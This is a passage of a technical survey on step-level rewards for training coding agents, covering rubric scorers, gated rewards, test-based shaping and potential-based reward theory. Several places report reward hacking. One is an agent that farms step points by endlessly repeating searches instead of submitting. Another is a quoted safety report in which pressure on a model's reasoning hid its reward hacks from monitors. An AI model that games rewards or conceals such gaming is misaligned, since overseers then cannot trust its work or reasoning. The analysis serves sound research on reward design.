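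Real chances of success would separate the two groups clearly. In the earlier seven-step repair, the chance of success after each step averages 0.70 over the successful attempt and 0.44 over the version where the agent submits right after its first edit.

If these are the reward model's own scores from the guided runs, lookahead itself may have narrowed the gap, because it selects actions that the model overrates. This also raised the scores of failed attempts in the Nebius experiments. But the Nebius critic, which was trained on test results, still scored successes noticeably higher than failures.

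### How a failed attempt collects its points

An invented bug shows how hand-written rewards can miss the difference. A program converts file sizes such as "10 KB" into bytes, and a user reports that "10 kb" in lower case causes an error. The agent has to fix this, and the hidden tests also include "10 mb" and "10 gb".

Suppose a step earns one point for each of these, with weights made up for the example: running a command without an error, not repeating an earlier action, opening a relevant file for the first time, editing a file that the developers changed, and running tests that all pass. The agent finds the right function but adds a special case for "kb" alone. The repository's existing tests use only capital letters, so they pass.

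The table compares labels from these points with labels from the final test result, using γ = 0.9 for both. Dividing the discounted sums by 15, the total points in the attempt, keeps them between 0 and 1.

| Step | What the agent does | Points | Label from points | Label from tests, failed fix | Label from tests, correct fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the function | 2 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.59 |
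| 2 | Opens the file that contains it | 3 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Edits the function | 3 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 4 | Runs the existing tests, which pass | 3 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Reads through its changes | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 6 | Submits | 2 | 0.13 | 0 | 1 |

The failed attempt earns every point that the rules offer for these six actions. Another agent could take the same steps but convert the whole unit to upper case, which would fix all the sizes. Its one-line edit would be in the same function of the same file, so it would get the same points and labels even though its attempt would succeed. The rules check where the agent made its edit, but not whether the new line is right.

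A less tidy successful attempt can even score lower per step than the failed one. Suppose an agent opens an irrelevant file, then the right one, and writes a script that reproduces the bug. The script crashes, as it should, so the agent loses the point for running without an error. Its first edit breaks a test. It makes another edit, reruns the same tests, loses the point for avoiding repetition, and submits a correct fix. It earns 19 points in nine steps, or 2.1 per step, compared with 2.5 for the failed attempt. Reproducing a bug and rerunning tests after a change are good habits, but these rules discourage both. More careful rules could make exceptions for them, but their author would have to think of each exception in advance.

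Labels based on the final test result avoid this problem because they don't depend on a description of good work. They can be wrong for single steps, such as the sensible search in the failed attempt, but averaging over many attempts can correct that. Averaging can't correct the hand-written labels in the same way, because if correct and incorrect fixes get the same points, more data only reinforces the model's tendency to score them equally.

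### Labels that count the remaining steps

The sums in the table also move in an unexpected direction. A label based on the test result rises as a successful attempt approaches its end, while the label based on points falls from 0.79 to 0.13. If every step earns c points and L steps are left, counting the current one, the discounted sum is

c(1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ).

With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, this is 14.4 with twelve steps left, 5.4 with three left and 2 at the last step. The label depends mostly on how many steps remain and only slightly on the quality of the current action. The nine-step success starts with a higher label (0.86) than the shorter attempt (0.79) because its points accumulate over more steps.

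Submitting then looks like the worst thing the agent can do. At the end of its repair, it could submit for 2 points, or run another harmless command and then submit, for 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 points. A model that learned this would always favor delaying submission, even when the fix is correct. The guided agent in the experiment finished sooner, so this effect can't have dominated. The real rewards may subtract points for repetition, or the scaling may remove part of the difference in length. An agent also can't postpone submission if all the candidates it has written are submissions.

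Adding the final test result to the other rewards solves the problem only if its reward is large enough compared with theirs. In the six-step example, one extra point for a correct fix would raise the first label's sum from 11.8 to 12.4. To double that sum, a correct fix would have to earn 20 points, more than all the other rewards in the attempt combined. In Nebius's 2024 critic, the final result did outweigh the other rewards combined, but the small step rewards could still make waiting score higher.

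### Tying the points to the outcome

Dihan and Khan conclude that the reward model made the agent's interaction more efficient and improved its actions, and that aligning step rewards with final success remains a challenge. The drop from 15.2 steps to 12.2 supports the efficiency claim only if steps matter more than money. Whether the actions improved is also uncertain. The agent may have avoided wasted searches, but Nebius's critics with a low discount factor also shortened attempts, partly by leading the agent to skip tests. Counting how often the guided agent reproduced the bug and tested its changes would help show whether it was skipping useful work.

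The guided agent also differs from the unguided agent in two ways, since it considers several actions and a model selects among them. A control run that picked among the candidates at random would show how much the scores contribute. This would be especially useful here because the scores barely separate successful attempts from failed ones.

The existing trajectories could supply better labels without much extra work. Dihan and Khan could fit the weights to the final test results instead of choosing them by hand, which would show how much opening a relevant file or running a clean command improves the odds of success. Rewards that are equally common in successes and failures would get a weight near zero. The fitted weights would still miss the mistake in the file-size example, where both agents earn identical points, so the reward model would also have to learn directly from the outcome.

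One way to do this is to add the scaled points to the test result, as Shum and colleagues did with their verifier's score, so that no failure could outscore a success. The points could then distinguish a failed attempt that found the right file from one that didn't come close to finding it. In the file-size example, the first search would get 0.79 in the failed attempt and 1.79 in the successful one. The labels for early steps would again be noisy, and averaging out the noise would take far more attempts than the roughly one per task that Dihan and Khan appear to have used.

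## Rubrics written for each issue as a measure of progress, spring 2026

SWE-Shepherd applied the same rules to every issue, so a wrong edit in the right file could earn as many points as a correct one. In another project from April 2026, Han, Xie and colleagues at the Chinese phone maker vivo had a language model write a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each issue (*SWE-TRACE*, 2026). Such a rubric can specify what a particular fix has to do, unlike the 24 behavioral labels that OpenHands used for all its data.

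### Criteria for a single issue

The rubrics cover four things: which files or functions the agent should look at, what kind of change it should make, whether it searches, edits and checks in a sensible order, and how many steps it should need. Each criterion has a weight w_k. A finished attempt gets the score

s = Σ w_k q_k,

where q_k, between 0 and 1, is how well the attempt meets criterion k.

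Here is an invented rubric for the file-size bug in the previous section, where "10 KB" works and "10 kb" causes an error. One agent adds a special case for "kb". The other makes the correct fix, converting every unit to upper case, but also repeats a check unnecessarily.

| Criterion | Weight | Special case for "kb" | All units to upper case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the function that converts sizes | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
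| Changes how the function matches every unit | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Searches, edits and checks without repetition | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finishes within 15 steps | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The second criterion is the decisive one, and writing it requires realizing that "mb" and "gb" matter too. Anyone who can write it has nearly solved the issue. For the training issues, Han and colleagues had the language model MiniMax 2.5 write the rubrics using information stored with each task. They then fine-tuned another model to write rubrics for new issues without access to the fix.

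### Learning from pairs of attempts

Han and colleagues trained the scorer on comparisons between two attempts at the same issue. In some pairs, one attempt passed the tests and the other failed. In others, both were plausible, and MiniMax 2.5 preferred one of them after consulting the rubric. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(s⁺ − s⁻),

where s⁺ is the score of the preferred attempt, s⁻ is the score of the other, and σ again squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1.

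Suppose the scorer at first gives the correct fix 0.50 and the special case 0.60. The difference is −0.10 and the loss is 0.744. If training raises the correct fix's score to 0.90 and leaves the special case at 0.60, as in the table, the loss falls to 0.554.

The two scores in a pair can differ by at most 1, so the loss can't fall below 0.313. The push to separate them, 1 − σ(s⁺ − s⁻), only weakens from 0.50 for a tie to 0.27 at the maximum difference, whereas with unlimited scores it would fade once they were far apart. Training therefore drives an attempt that wins all its comparisons towards 1 and one that loses them all towards 0, even if they differ only slightly in quality.

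The loss also does not determine the overall level of the scores. Adding 0.10 to the score of every attempt at one issue would leave the loss unchanged, so 0.70 can mean a good attempt at one issue and a poor one at another. As with scorers P and Q earlier, such a shift is harmless when training compares attempts at the same issue, but distorting the distances between scores is harmful.

MiniMax 2.5 wrote the original rubrics, judged pairs, and was one of the teachers whose attempts the agents learned to imitate. The scorer may therefore have learned to give higher scores to attempts that resemble MiniMax's own.

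### A scorer of finished attempts, applied to unfinished ones

The SWE-TRACE abstract describes detailed feedback on intermediate steps, but according to the method section, the scorer gives one number to a completed attempt and no reward to single steps. In training, SWE-TRACE is therefore closer to the SWE-RM verifier than to a process reward model.

Only at run time does the scorer judge single steps. The agent proposes several actions, and the scorer reads the history with each candidate added to the end. The scaffold can simply execute the action with the highest score, or it can draw one with a probability proportional to

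π(a | h) × exp(β u(a)),

where π is the policy's own probability for action a after history h, u is the score and β sets the strength of the guidance. With β = 5, a lead of 0.30 in the score makes an action about 4.5 times as likely relative to its rival.

An unmet criterion is a fault in a finished attempt, but early in a run most criteria are unmet because the agent hasn't reached them yet. Suppose the agent knows the name of the size function but hasn't read it, and can either open the file or edit the function blind. Opening the file first is the better choice, but only the blind edit might meet the criterion with the largest weight. The 15-step limit doesn't help distinguish the two actions, because every attempt is within it at step 2. A candidate action also has no output yet, unlike the actions in a finished attempt.

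The effect may be smaller than this example suggests. All candidates share the same history, so anything that generally lowers the scores of unfinished attempts cancels out when the candidates are compared. A criterion about where to look also makes sense at any point in a run. The critic that Zainullina and colleagues trained avoided most of this mismatch by learning to make a prediction at every turn.

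Han and colleagues had suitable examples, since they kept the actions they rejected while generating training data. They say these are useful for training process reward models, but their description of the scorer's training mentions only pairs of whole attempts. A simple check would be to cut off both attempts in a known pair after 5, 10 and 20 steps and count how often the scorer still prefers the right one. The paper reports only the resolve rates of the guided agents.

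### Scoring one action with the fix in hand

The score used to generate training data does apply to single actions. Han and colleagues had a language model insert bugs into working code from 77 repositories and kept about 60,000 of 140,000 candidate tasks. Because they had the original code, they knew each fix. They limited the bugs to functions that the repository's tests exercise and showed the model those tests, which raised the share of usable tasks from 35.0% to 50.7% in a comparison on 25 repositories.

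At each step, a teacher model proposed several kinds of action, such as locating the fault, inspecting code, editing and checking. An automatic judge with access to the hidden tests and the fix ran each candidate in a separate copy of the environment, or in a lighter test mode, and calculated

S = λ₁Δ_test + λ₂Δ_scope + λ₃Δ_patch + λ₄Δ_info − λ₅C_tokens − λ₆C_repeat.

The four gains are improvement in the tests, movement towards the faulty region, agreement with the hidden fix, and useful information gained. The two penalties are for tokens and repetition. The paper doesn't give the weights λ, so the next table sets them all to 1. The agent has just read the size function, and the hidden tests cover "kb", "mb" and "gb".

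| Candidate action | Tests | Region | Match to fix | Information | Costs | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a special case for "kb" | 0.33 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Convert every unit to upper case | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Write a script that reproduces the error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Open the same file again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | −1.10 |

This definition of progress separates the two fixes and also credits searching and testing. In the earlier seven-step repair, it would reward the agent for running the tests at step 5, which revealed the broken test. However, it looks only one action ahead, so reproducing the error loses to any working edit among the candidates. The selected attempts may therefore contain many edits that succeed the first time. An agent that imitates them may learn to edit before it has enough evidence, with nothing to filter out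 its bad guesses. Scoring by match to the hidden fix can also penalize a different repair that is just as good.

### What each stage added

Han and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives resolve rates in percent.

| Training or search | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating ordinary successful attempts | 33.6 | 56.4 |
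| Imitating attempts selected action by action | 37.8 | 59.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on test results | 36.2 | 61.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the rubric score added | 38.9 | 63.5 |
| Rubric-trained agent, choosing among complete attempts | 40.2 | 69.9 |
| Rubric-trained agent, guided at every step | 40.7 | 71.2 |

Selecting actions one by one gave the small model its largest gain, 4.2 points, and cut its average attempt from 74 steps to 66. Reinforcement learning on test results alone left the model below its starting point. Adding the rubric score raised results over test-only training by 2.7 points for the small model and 2.4 for the large one, and both models used about 10% fewer tokens. A single run on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, so the similar gains across the two models are better evidence than either gain alone.

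The agents being compared may also differ in more than their reward. When the history gets too long, SWE-TRACE keeps the exact text of important earlier steps, which it selects partly using its rubric-based judgments. The paper doesn't specify whether the agent trained on test results alone had this memory.

Guidance at every step raised the larger model's resolve rate by 7.7 points, far more than the 0.9 points that Zou and colleagues gained with a stronger agent and an untrained judge. Guided attempts took 36.5 minutes per issue, compared with 63.8 for choosing among complete attempts and 22.4 for a single unguided attempt. The number of executed actions rose from 70 to 128. Executing one chosen action per step should not by itself increase that number, so either the scaffold executed more than one candidate at some steps or the guided attempts were much longer.

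The run-time gain is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which tests the rubric writer can read. It says that the rubric writer works without knowing the answer, but the formula for the rubric writer lists the test suite as an input, both in training and at run time. If that suite included the benchmark's hidden tests, the rubrics could reveal what the graders check.

### Keeping every success above every failure

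A rubric score in the reward could teach an agent to satisfy the rubric instead of fixing the bug. To prevent this, Han and colleagues combine the score with the test result:

R = (1 − γ)s if the tests fail, and R = γ + (1 − γ)s if they pass.

Here γ is a constant between 0.5 and 1, not a discount factor. With γ = 0.8, failures receive between 0 and 0.2 and successes between 0.8 and 1, so every success scores at least 2γ − 1 = 0.6 higher than every failure. SWE-RM's reward for finished attempts is s for a failure and 1 + s for a success. This is twice what the formula gives at γ = 0.5, where the minimum gap is zero.

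The margin preserves the order of attempts at one issue but not the strength of the training signal. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows two invented groups of four attempts with γ = 0.8.

| Issue | Tests | Rubric score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pass | 0.90 | 0.98 | +1.13 |
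| First | Pass | 0.30 | 0.86 | +0.84 |
| First | Fail | 0.80 | 0.16 | −0.84 |
| First | Fail | 0.20 | 0.04 | −1.13 |
| Second | Fail | 0.80 | 0.16 | +1.39 |
| Second | Fail | 0.60 | 0.12 | +0.28 |
| Second | Fail | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.28 |
| Second | Fail | 0.30 | 0.06 | −1.39 |

The best failure at the second issue gets a larger advantage than either success at the first, because dividing by the small standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.2. This helps if the rubric is good, but if it names the wrong function, the agent learns to edit that function on the hardest issues, and the factor of 0.2 does not weaken the training signal.

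Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, show how badly this can go when an agent almost never succeeds. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that could take at most 15 turns. A correct patch earned 10 points, a wrong one 0, an empty one −1 and a failure to submit −2. Each step could earn another 0.4 points for correct formatting, the choice of tool and a tool call that ran without error.

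The agent learned to avoid submitting, even though a success always earned more than a failure. Without discounting, 15 harmless searches and no submission earn 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4 points, while submitting a wrong patch after five steps earns 5 × 0.4 = 2. The model solved 0.2% of Verified tasks, so the 10 points for solving one had almost no influence. After 100 training updates, the share of attempts that ended with a submission had fallen from 47.6% to 1.4%. Sun and colleagues found the agent repeating search commands until it ran out of turns.

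Sun and colleagues' remedy is a gate that counts the step rewards only if the outcome reward reaches a threshold. In the main experiment, attempts with no submission or an empty patch lost all their step rewards. The printed formula would also cancel the step rewards of patches that fail the tests, which is inconsistent with the explanation and the experiments with other thresholds. When they counted step rewards only for successful attempts, submissions and edits increased more slowly than when any submission was enough to keep the step rewards.

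After 75 updates with the gate, 93.8% of attempts ended with a submission. But the agent had changed the repository in only 22.4% of attempts, so about 71% ended with an empty submission. The gate stopped the agent from collecting points by never finishing, but the resolve rate was still 0.2%.

### Fixed rubrics and a judge that knows the fix

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, avoided combining the two rewards by using rubrics only to choose training examples. Their work at ByteDance's AI laboratory Seed used four criteria written by people, the same for every issue and with equal weights:

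- following a set workflow, including running tests and reproducing the bug;
- gaining useful information;
- using earlier findings to plan the next steps;
- avoiding errors and loops.

The judge is a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict. It also reads the gold patch, which provides issue-specific information missing from the fixed criteria.

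In one version, the agent proposes several actions, and the judge gives each 0 to 4 points per criterion without seeing any output. In another, the agent produces several continuations of five or seven steps, and the judge sees their outputs and compares them in pairs. Huang and colleagues expect the longer version to suit weaker judges, because differences between single actions are often too small to recognize. But a bad habit can go unchecked until the continuation ends. In both versions, the agent trains only on attempts that finally pass the tests.

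Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 attempts. When they selected the attempts by test results alone, its score on Verified rose from 28.0% to 36.6%. When the judge chose among candidate actions at each step, the model reached 39.3% with three candidates and 42.6% with five. Segments with three candidates gave scores of 40.2% and 40.5%. The agent trained with five candidates also ran tests in more of its attempts than the one trained without the judge (87.8% compared with 81.7%) and needed fewer turns (32.0 compared with 35.2). It is therefore less likely to have saved steps by skipping checks, a possibility that SWE-Shepherd left open.

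The judge solved only 43% of the tasks as an agent, but it still helped a stronger model that started at 48.0%. That model rose to 50.6% with the judge's selection and fell to 46.8% without it. A judge that can read the gold patch doesn't need to find the fix itself, so these results don't show that the same judge could guide an agent on a new issue.

Huang and colleagues suggest using their rubric scores in reinforcement learning. That could cause a problem if the judge also scores the agent's written reasoning, as the criterion about planning might require. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which training also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions became 26%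 more common. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. A judge that scores reasoning could likewise teach the agent to describe careful work without doing any, so it would be safer to show the judge only the agent's actions and their outputs.

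### Progress as facts the agent has found

A judge that is given the fix may also favor a lucky guess, such as an edit to the right line before the agent has seen any reason to change it. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper from the National University of Singapore, two other universities and Microsoft Research Asia, proposes a measure of progress that gives such guesses no credit. The researchers turn each gold patch into a graph of facts to discover and milestones to reach, with a median of 18 items per issue. One language model proposes the items, and another removes those that nobody would think to look for without knowing the fix. Arrows show which items must come before others.

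An item counts as established when the agent has taken the required kind of action and the outputs so far support the item's statement. If N is the set of items that a step newly establishes and A is the set that was available before it, the step's progress is

|N| / max(|A|, 1) if every item in N was available, and 0 otherwise.

For the file-size bug, a small graph might give these scores.

| Step | Newly established | Available before the step | Progress |
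|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the function | Its location | Its location; the error with "10 kb" | 1/2 |
| Reads the function | It accepts only capital letters | That fact; the error with "10 kb" | 1/2 |
| Runs it with "10 kb" | The error | The error | 1 |
| Writes a plan | Accept units in any case | The plan | 1 |
| Edits the function | The edit | The edit | 1 |
| Runs the tests | A successful check | The check | 1 |

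Reproducing the bug now earns full credit, whereas the invented rules in the previous section took a point away for it. An edit made straight after reading the function would get 0. Oddly, the formula also gives 0 to a step that both writes the plan and makes the edit, because the edit wasn't available when the step began. The scores depend on how many items are available, so a score of 1 doesn't mean twice as much progress as 1/2.

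A program uses this score to assemble training attempts. A teacher model that can't see the fix writes several ten-step continuations. The program may replace one step in each to steer it towards an available item, and the teacher continues from there. The new step may refer only to files and names that have already appeared in outputs, and a language model checks that the evidence supports the step's reasoning. The program selects the shortest continuation that makes enough progress, keeps its first half and repeats the process. Only attempts that pass the tests enter the training data.

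A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these attempts solved 50.4% of Verified, compared with 39.6% when trained on ordinary attempts selected by test results alone. The average cost per task fell from $0.92 to $0.78. With the new training set cut to the size of the old one, the model solved 42.4%, so most of the gain came from having more attempts, many of them on issues that the teacher couldn't solve unaided. Using the extra computation for four times as many additional teacher attempts did not close the gap.

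The researchers attribute the 2.8-point gain at equal size to better attempts. But the smaller set was a random sample of the new one, so it also included some of the harder issues, which may account for part of the gain.

In ordinary attempts, the share of the graph's items established had a correlation of about 0.36 with solving the issue. When the researchers showed the graph to a model that couldn't see the fix, its success rate rose from around 30% to at least 94%. The graph nearly gives away the answer, so using it to rewrite steps is risky. Without the check on replaced steps, the trained agent's resolve rate fell from 50.4% to 43.2%.

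## Running the hidden tests during the attempt, September 2026

Issue-specific rubrics and fact graphs still depend on language models to write the criteria or to judge whether an attempt meets them. In September 2026, Cui and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tencent presented SWE-MILE, a training method that takes step rewards from the repository itself. It runs the hidden tests after every edit and records which relevant files the agent has seen. It uses no reward model or judge. When the researchers trained the same agent with several kinds of reward, the SWE-MILE version solved the most tasks.

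### Files seen and tests fixed

The navigation measure, Φ_nav, tracks which relevant files the agent has found and read. A file is relevant if the gold patch changes it or the dataset's builders have marked it. Each relevant file scores 0.2 once a search has listed it and 1 once the agent has seen its content, and Φ_nav is the average of these scores. Only text that reached the model counts, so a failed attempt to open a file adds nothing. A file keeps its highest score, so rereading it doesn't raise Φ_nav.

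The verification measure comes from the tests:

Φ_test = p − 0.1d − 0.5b.

Here p is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, b is the share of pass-to-pass tests the agent has broken, and d is 1 if it has broken any and 0 otherwise. The fixed penalty matters because there are so many pass-to-pass tests. Without it, breaking one test in 500 would lower the measure by only 0.001.

Cui and colleagues combine the measures with small weights, and reward each step by the change:

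Φ = 0.05 Φ_nav + 0.2 Φ_test, and r_t = Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}.

The table applies this to the earlier seven-step repair, with its 4 fail-to-pass tests, 50 pass-to-pass tests and one relevant file. The backward-credit column is explained below.

| Step | What the agent does | Φ afterwards | Reward | With backward credit | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs a search that lists the relevant file | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.044 | +0.05 |
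| 2 | Opens an irrelevant file | 0.010 | 0 | 0.037 | −0.02 |
| 3 | Opens the relevant file | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.074 | +0.17 |
| 4 | Makes a first edit | 0.178 | 0.128 | 0.140 | +0.10 |
| 5 | Runs the repository's tests | 0.178 | 0 | 0.013 | +0.05 |
| 6 | Makes a second edit | 0.250 | 0.072 | 0.072 | +0.22 |
| 7 | Submits | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | +0.03 |

After step 4, three of the four target tests pass and one of the 50 others fails, so Φ_test is 0.75 − 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.64. Multiplying this by 0.2 gives the reward of 0.128. The seven rewards add up to 0.25.

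Running the tests still earns nothing, and the first edit still earns more than the second. But the measure gives different rewards to the two fixes for the file-size bug, which SWE-Shepherd's hand-written rules scored the same. With three hidden tests, the special case for "kb" earns 0.067 and the general fix earns 0.2.

### Credit for the steps that led there

A correct edit usually depends on earlier searching and reading, so SWE-MILE passes part of each reward back to the steps before it:

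C_t = r_t + λ(γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …), with λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9.

For the irrelevant file at step 2, this gives

0.2 × (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.9² × 0.128 + 0.9⁴ × 0.072) = 0.037,

nearly three times what running the tests earns. Backward credit depends on how soon a reward follows a step, and not on whether the step helped to produce it. Training should still favor the better choice on average, because opening the relevant file straight after the search would have earned 0.074.

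*WorkRover* (2026) describes a training method for office-type tasks that passes credit back more selectively. The method records which outputs later turns use. A turn that reads a table can share the credit when a later turn computes a checked result from it, and if no earlier turn qualifies, the later turn keeps all the credit. A similar rule for repositories would give no credit for the irrelevant file. It could also credit the test run at step 5 if the software could establish that the second edit relied on the test output.

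Cui and colleagues add C_t to the attempt's outcome advantage, which is its test result minus the average result of the other attempts at the same task. They also subtract 0.25 for an invalid tool call, as much as the entire repair earns. With 16 attempts, of which m succeed, each failure has an outcome advantage of −m/15. Suppose the agent submits right after its first edit and fails. If one other attempt succeeded, the edit's total is −0.067 + 0.128 = +0.061, so training reinforces the edit despite the failure. If eight succeeded, the total is −0.405, so training still discourages the edit, but less than it would without the step reward. The step rewards can therefore reinforce good steps in failed attempts mainly on tasks that the agent rarely solves.

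Step rewards have no effect on tasks the agent never solves, because SWE-MILE returns a task to the pool without training on it when all 16 attempts fail, however many tests they fixed. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a way to learn from such groups of attempts by giving partial credit in the final reward. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 new requirements gets 0.25, but one that meets all 12 and breaks a single existing test gets 0. This strict rule prevents an agent from trading old features for new ones. It would be too harsh in the middle of a repair, because a useful first edit that temporarily broke one test would get no reward.

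### Testing a copy while the agent keeps working

Cui and colleagues start every attempt with two identical sandboxes so that they can get these test results without making the agent wait. The agent works in one. After each action, the software compares fingerprints of the repository and queues the action if any file has changed. The second sandbox, called the shadow, replays the queued actions in order and runs the hidden tests after each one, without showing the agent the results.

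In one training run of 9,600 attempts, about one step in twelve changed the repository, so an average attempt needed four of these test runs. Each test run took 1.79 seconds to replay the action and 7.31 seconds to run the tests, or about 36 seconds for all four. Most of that time overlapped with the model writing its next actions, so the attempt finished only 2.07 seconds later.

The shadow starts fresh and only moves forward, so it avoids having to restore a container from the middle of a run. But the replay must be faithful. Cui and colleagues argue that repositories in sandboxes meet this condition better than websites, which can change for outside reasons. However, the queue contains only actions that change repository files. If the agent installs a missing package elsewhere in the sandbox, the shadow may lack it and report failures that the agent didn't cause. The final reward would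 still be right, because the last test run happens in the agent's own sandbox.

SWE-MILE also trains agents to write whole repositories from a specification, where testing takes far longer. An average attempt had about 27 test runs of 309 seconds each, or 2.3 hours of testing for 29 minutes of agent work. The researchers used four shadows per attempt and tested consecutive edits to the same files only once. In 35% of attempts, testing was complete when the agent finished, and in 96% it was complete by the end of the batch. The shadows run on the training machines' processors and memory, which would otherwise be mostly idle.

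*CodeLift* (2026) proposes running the hidden tests only when the agent tests its own work, since an agent that runs tests may be treating its code as ready. All actions leading up to a change in the hidden results then share one score. This avoids testing half-finished edits but assigns credit less precisely. In the seven-step repair, steps 1 to 5 would form a single segment, so the step involving the irrelevant file would earn as much as the first edit.

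### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Rewarding changes in a measure of progress is an old idea. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which extra rewards can guide a learner without changing what it should finally learn, and gave a guarantee for rewards of this kind. Poorly chosen rewards can teach the wrong behavior. Klassen's lecture slides (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalized for riding away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

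The theorem gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Every move from s to a new state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor of the original problem. A policy is optimal with the extra rewards exactly when it was optimal without them. The reason is that the best achievable action value becomes

Q_new(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action in state s loses the same amount, so their order stays the same. Action value and advantage agree on candidates in one state for the same reason. Klassen notes that the equation holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the theorem's converse for extra rewards that depend on the transition: without further assumptions about the environment or its rewards, only this form preserves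 the best policies, apart from rescaling the reward.

Attempts that end need one more condition, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derived by adding up the extra rewards over N steps. All the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

The agent's actions affect the final state but not the starting state. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With the extra rewards, the first ending scores 100 + 10γ and the second scores 1,000γ, so the worse ending scores higher whenever γ is above about 0.10. Setting the potential to 0 wherever an attempt ends fixes this.

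### Where SWE-MILE leaves the theorem behind

SWE-MILE's basic reward has the form the theorem requires, with γ = 1. The navigation measure depends on what the agent has already read, but the theorem allows this if the state includes the agent's history. The method does depart from the theorem in three ways.

Its potential isn't 0 at the end, so the successful repair keeps its 0.25 and the attempt that fails after step 4 keeps 0.178. Including this partial credit in the total can favor an agent that solves fewer tasks. Suppose one agent solves 20% of tasks and fixes nothing in the rest, while another solves 12% and leaves three quarters of the target tests passing in the rest. Ignoring the rewards for reading, the first averages 0.20 × 1.2 = 0.24 and the second averages 0.12 × 1.2 + 0.88 × 0.15 = 0.276. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that giving a milestone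 bonus only once stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which attempts the rewards favor.

Meeting the condition would remove much of what makes the method useful. If the final potential were 0 and each step received the sum of all the extra rewards from then on, that sum would be −Φ(s) whatever the action, where s is the state before the step. The extra rewards could make the updates less noisy, but on average they wouldn't change which actions training reinforces.

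The condition can also mislead a learner that mostly responds to immediate rewards. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyzes a navigation game in which the potential is negative until the agent reaches the goal. Falling into lava ends the game and resets the potential to 0. An agent that falls in halfway to the goal therefore earns an extra reward of 0.5, while a step forward earns at most 0.12. The coding equivalent would be a penalty of 0.25 for submitting a finished repair.

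Backward credit is another departure, because it counts a later reward twice, adding a fraction of it to the earlier step. Breaking one of 50 tests and repairing it in the next step should earn −0.022 and then +0.022. Backward credit changes the first reward to −0.018, so the two rewards no longer cancel, though training still discourages breaking the test.

Clipping is potentially more serious, though it applies only to whole-repository tasks. For these tasks, the test measure is the number of passing tests rather than the fraction, with a weight of 0.1, and SWE-MILE clips the change in one step to between −6 and +3 tests. An agent that breaks ten tests at once therefore loses 0.6. If it then repairs them with four edits to different files, fixing three, three, three and one, it gains 1.0. It ends up with a net reward of 0.4 even though the same tests pass as before. Cui and colleagues report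 no such behavior, and their agents came to take fewer steps, not more.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

Researchers have also tried to derive step rewards from final results alone, using points that several attempts share. Choudhury's averages in the household game required identical histories. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, required only the same state, such as the same web page or room. Their method, GiGPO, compares the discounted returns of all the actions that different attempts took in that state and adds the result to the usual comparison of whole attempts.

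GraphGPO, by Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, merges all the attempts at a task into one map of states and moves. The distance d of a state is the smallest number of steps from there to success along any recorded route, even one that combines parts of different attempts. A step that leads to state s′ receives

ω^(d(s′) + 1), with ω between 0 and 1,

and GraphGPO compares it with the other steps from the same state. A state with no recorded route to success gets the largest known distance plus one.

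In this invented shopping task, two attempts reach the same page of search results. One opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. The other moves to the next page and never finds the item. The table uses γ = ω = 0.9 and shows how far each action is above or below the average, before any division by the standard deviation.

| Action on the results page | GiGPO | GraphGPO |
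|---|---|---|
| Opens the right item | +0.357 | +0.124 |
| Opens the wrong item | +0.186 | −0.029 |
| Goes to the next page | −0.543 | −0.095 |

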